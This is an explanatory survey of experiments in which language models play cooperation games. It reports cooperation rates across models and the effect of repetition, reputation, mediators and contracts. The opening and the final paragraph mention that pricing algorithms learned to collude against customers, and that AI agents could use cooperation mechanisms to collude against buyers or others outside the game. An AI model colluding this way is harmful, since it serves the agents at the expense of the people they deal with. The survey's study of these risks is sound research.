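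In *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues built reciprocity more directly into their program. It chose among ready-made strategies, and under some of them it proposed a way to share the gains and punished a partner who didn't follow it. When it could also exchange simple messages with its partner, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with one another.

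Ordinary learning programs sometimes cooperate too, if they remember earlier moves. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pricing programs learned to cooperate at customers' expense by keeping prices high and punishing a rival that cut them, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

### CoopEval: six models and four games

Those programs had to train on each game separately, but a language model can play any game that a researcher describes in words. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare several mechanisms, which are changes to a game's rules that let selfish players do well by cooperating. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without written reasoning before it answers. Developers have since released newer models.

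The models played four games. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players chose whether to pay into a fund that grew by half and was then split equally among them. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2 and the other got the lower price minus 2. In the trust game, one player chose whether to invest with a second, who chose at the same time whether to share the returns.

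In the repeated games, δ was 0.8. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.63 in the trust game. The agents could see only the last three rounds, but a defector would lose more from even three rounds of retaliation than it had gained by defecting. Selfish players therefore had good reason to cooperate if they expected their partners to retaliate.

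The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, left out the games' names and used neutral tags for the moves. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. On the scale in the table, 0 is the average payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the average when everybody cooperates. The figures for single games are the reported payoffs converted to that scale.

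| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation: also the records of earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
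| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. The models that answered without reasoning defected too, although Millidge expects values to disappear among agents that can calculate every case.

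Repetition promoted cooperation much more in some games than in others. In the public goods game, a player who retaliates against one defector also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of that game and of the traveller's dilemma, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

### How selection raised repetition to 0.99

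Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. They started with equal shares of all six models and ran 1,000 steps of a version of the replicator dynamics, using the payoffs they had measured.

The public goods game shows why this helped. Each player earns 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Under repetition, the six models' average scores in the mixed population were all between 1.14 and 1.20, because even the cooperative models kept meeting defectors and retaliating. As the less cooperative models became rarer, the others more often met partners who cooperated back. By the end, the two Gemini models and Claude scored about 1.49 or 1.50 against the remaining population, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen would have scored between 1.24 and 1.31.

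Without a mechanism, selection had the opposite effect. It drove out GPT-4o, whose occasional cooperation the others exploited, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

No model learned anything during the simulation, so the figure of 0.99 describes a change in which models people use. No new strategies could appear either. The cycles in García and van Veelen's simulations depend on newcomers that behave like the residents until something unusual happens, so a contest among six fixed models can't show whether cooperation would last once developers released new models.

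### Why reputation did worst

In the reputation games, every player got a new partner each round and saw part of that partner's record. The models defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners who had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

Punishing also damaged a player's own record, as it does under image scoring. Suppose one of six players always defects, and the other five cooperate with everyone except that player. Each of the five has a one-in-five chance of meeting the defector in any round, so after three rounds an average of 49 percent of them will have met the defector and have a defection on their record. If their next partners punish them for it, those partners get bad records too.

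The second version of the game also showed whom a partner had faced and how those players had behaved earlier. In theory, this lets a player tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, but average payoffs fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good. Uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58 percent of decisions, while reciprocity never appeared.

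In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the models' score also fell from 0.54 to 0.41 and then 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9. The score should have risen, because a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

The models could coordinate with changing partners in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates. They averaged 4.96 of a possible 5 points with the simpler records and 3.67 with no mechanism. The records helped them coordinate, but did not get them to cooperate in games where they could gain by defecting.

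The researchers couldn't calculate the effect of selection on reputation, because each result depended on a changing group of partners rather than on one pairing. Selection might have helped here too, or the good reciprocators might have lost out because of their damaged records.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator makes moves for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If one player refuses, the other gets the same payoff by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, even in a single round.

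A contract instead changes the payoffs by moving points between players. If anyone who defects must pay their partner 2 points, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 points, while defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel.

Each model designed and proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect if the players accepted it. The designs were often good. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen frequently failed to use a good mediator, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts. GPT-4o sometimes recognised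 that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts did not always divide the gains equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too generous when it had a contract, a weakness that usually disappeared once selection had reduced the number of defectors.

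The scores for mediators and contracts also depend on enforcement built into the experiment. No player could take a move back from the mediator or refuse a payment it owed. Repeated play doesn't need such enforcement, so its lower average score is in one way more impressive.

### Differences between providers and generations

In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models performed similarly at coordinating and at competing in auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The table shows three of the models.

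| Model | Cooperated overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat and often kept cooperating even when nobody could punish it for defecting any more. Gemini 3 Pro also returned cooperation, but it always defected in round ten, the last round. Defecting only in the last round is the best possible play against tit-for-tat. Backward induction leads to defection from the start only if the partner is assumed to reason the same way. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22 percent) than after its partner cooperated (14 percent), a pattern no theory recommends.

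New versions of a model often cooperated at very different rates from old ones. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 to 57 percent over three generations of Google's Flash models. A company that upgrades its model could therefore get a much less or much more cooperative agent.

The comparison between large and small models is weaker because the nine largest models faced only scripted opponents, once for each combination of game and opponent, while the smaller ones also played each other. Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its small ones about 40 percent, but some of that gap could come from the difference in opponents.

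### Populations of strategies that models wrote

Other researchers ask a model for a complete strategy instead of a single move. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a model from the same provider then turned each strategy into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of 12 agents, those that earned more were more likely to replace others, until all 12 had the same attitude.

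The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies were typical. In a balanced population, its cooperative strategies averaged 2.6 points a round and its aggressive ones 1.6. Cooperative strategies earned about 3 points from each other and from neutral ones, while aggressive strategies earned less than 2 from any of the three kinds. Aggressive strategies took over in 2 percent of runs, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Across all four models and three prompt styles, that figure ranged from 2 to 27 percent.

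Mistakes removed much of this advantage, as they do for tit-for-tat. When every move had a 10 percent chance of flipping, the aggressive attitude took over in 14 to 40 percent of runs. When it also made up two thirds of the population at the start, it took over in 52 to 77 percent.

These results are weaker evidence of a model's own inclinations than the cooperation rates are, because the prompts told the model which attitude to adopt. They show that in a very long game, the cooperative strategies models write usually earn more than their attempts at exploitative ones, as Axelrod's tournaments would lead us to expect.

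Having each provider's model write the code also mixed up strategy with programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed that problem by using a single model to code the strategies of four Chinese developers' models. The aggressive attitude took over in 1 percent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average for the four developers was 5 percent, the same as for the Western models, so the developer mattered more than the country. The choice of coding model still affected the results, because many contests between cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly tied. Cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in 6 of 12 cases with one coding model and in 9 of 12 with another.

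### Do the agents respond to the stakes?

A high rate of cooperation could come from a fixed habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p.

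If each player pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half. When p is zero, there is no loss to prevent, so paying only makes the payer poorer.

The table shows how much each model paid on average when it played with copies of itself. In the last three columns, the prompt also said that only the player's own cash mattered.

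| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own cash | 10% risk, own cash | 90% risk, own cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was no risk. When the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini stopped paying at zero risk, but they still paid a full share to avoid a 10 percent risk, as a player who dreaded losing everything might. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

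The models often answered questions about the game better than they played it. When the researchers asked them separately whether paying or keeping brought more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers when the risk changed, but still paid the same amounts. Similarly, Borah's kings emptied the pool even though the models could say which plan earned more.

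The models also adapted poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players for 200 games. A model played perfectly in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those, perfect play meant contributing the fair share, which the model tended to do anyway. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it. Bad arithmetic may explain some of this, because the models had to add up the pool themselves.

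One unreliable partner could make a group miss its target if the group left no margin for error. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target. When a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group missed it in 19 of 30 games, usually because Qwen paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

### Changing the numbers, the language and the partner

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged, because the threshold for δ is a ratio. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scaling changes how language models play. Five models each played copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games, with prompts in five languages and payoffs from a hundredth to a thousand times the original.

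Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs, often rising for some models and falling for others. The effect also depended on the language. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt included "You are selfish" than if it included "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite.

The payoffs were prison penalties that players had to minimise, so a model that mixed up whether higher or lower numbers were better could produce strange results like these. The comparison between languages is also flawed, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise a reward. Neither problem explains why the same prompt in the same language led to different play when only the scale of the penalties changed.

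The theory of repeated play also predicts that people will cooperate less when their partners keep changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 percent with changing partners. One model cooperated in every round of both versions, and another cooperated 28 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 percent with changing partners. This evidence is weak because it comes from single runs of 100 rounds with older models. The stronger models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when their partners changed, as people do.

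### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the instructions explain some of the conflict between results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in the one-shot games of *CoopEval*, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points. It cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's repeated games, where the prompt contained the rules, the history and a request for a move. These games also differed in length, but Huynh and colleagues changed only the prompt, and Claude Haiku's payments when there was no risk fell from 18 to 0.3.

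Rankings of providers also depend on the task. Anthropic's large models were the most cooperative in Affonso's games, and two small OpenAI models were the least. When models wrote whole strategies, GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which older models played a donation game with reputations. Claude came first, Gemini second and GPT last. The studies used different models and tasks, so none of these rankings shows which company makes cooperative agents in general.

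Selection can help or harm cooperation depending on whom the agents compete with. In each of Huynh and colleagues' groups, the agent that contributes least ends up with the most money. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen, and at 90 percent risk the target was met in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents who met in random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, because an agent that made its own group fail did worse than agents in groups that succeeded.

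### Understanding, imitation or trained character

*CoopEval* provides the best evidence that models understand the strategic situation. Models that defected when nothing protected cooperation mostly cooperated when a mechanism did. They could also write contracts that made cooperation worthwhile. When they explained their moves, they usually referred to their own payoffs or to equilibrium. However, these explanations were sorted into categories by another copy of GPT-5.2, which was one of the players, and a written explanation may not show how a model reached its decision.

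The models' understanding seems patchy. A strategic player would ignore the scale of the payoffs and would stop contributing to a pool that was already full. Models also cooperated about equally in the repeated prisoner's dilemma whether δ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. All three values are well above the threshold of 0.5, so a strategic player could cooperate at every one, which makes this result weaker evidence of a gap in understanding.

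Models may instead imitate what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma. Many texts praise tit-for-tat, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays very much like it. Imitation could also explain why the scale matters, if unfamiliar numbers make the game look less like the textbook version. But it doesn't easily explain the trust game results in *CoopEval*. The researchers knew of no earlier work in which AI agents had played that version of the game, yet repetition brought more cooperation there than in the prisoner's dilemma. The models also responded to the mechanisms without being told the games' names.

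A third possibility is that developers train a cooperative character into their models. Anthropic's four large models cooperated at almost the same rate, between 69 and 71.5 percent, and referred to fairness and mutual benefit more often than other models did. Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, since they often cooperate in the last round, but he accepts that they may not think ahead to the end of the game. If they do have such a character, a prompt can easily override it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected when asked to maximise its own points in a single round. The defection could reflect obedience, which developers also train for.

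All three probably play some part, and how much each matters may differ between models. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in round ten looks like strategy. Qwen's refusal to pay in the last round looks more like habit, because it refused just as often when its payment was needed as when it wasn't.

### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could start by moving δ across the threshold. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a selfish player should defect when δ is 0.2 and may cooperate when it is 0.8. Only one number in the game's text would change, so a model that imitates familiar examples should behave much the same way in both versions. As a check, researchers could also multiply all the payoffs by ten, a change that a strategic player should ignore.

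They could also vary the game's story and its incentives separately, to test whether a player understands the incentives or only imitates what fits the story. One version would keep the two prisoners and their prosecutor but change the sentences so that confessing is worse for everyone. Another would put a true prisoner's dilemma in an unfamiliar story, such as two ships that share a damaged radio.

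Developers could test for character by running the same games on a model before and after they train it to be helpful and considerate. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the effect of this training, because the companies also use different data, model sizes and methods. The most informative games would be those in which the agent gains nothing by cooperating, such as an announced last round with a partner it will never meet again. Researchers should also vary the stated goal, to see how much of any cooperative character remains when the model is told to be selfish.

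### From games to deployed agents

An agent's score in a short game is a poor forecast of how it will behave in a real negotiation. An agent that negotiates for a company rarely receives a table of payoffs, and it has to work out what the other side wants, whether they will meet again and whether a broken promise was a mistake. It also has instructions from its owner, and the experiments suggest that a single sentence about the goal can change its behaviour more than the stakes do.

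The experiments are more useful for showing what can go wrong. A model that cooperates with copies of itself may fail with other models, as Gemini did when one Qwen joined its group. A new version of a model may behave quite differently from the old one. Showing agents more of each other's history may not help, so anyone building a marketplace for AI agents should test its reputation system with the models that will use it.

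Contracts are probably the easiest of these mechanisms to use outside the experiments, because companies can already enforce them through courts and payment systems. In the experiments, though, every outcome was visible and every payment was certain. Real agents may disagree about whether someone delivered what they promised, and some losses are hard to compensate with money.

More cooperation is not always better. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the mechanisms that help them cooperate to collude against people outside the game. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two sellers cooperate by naming the highest price, which benefits them at their buyers' expense.
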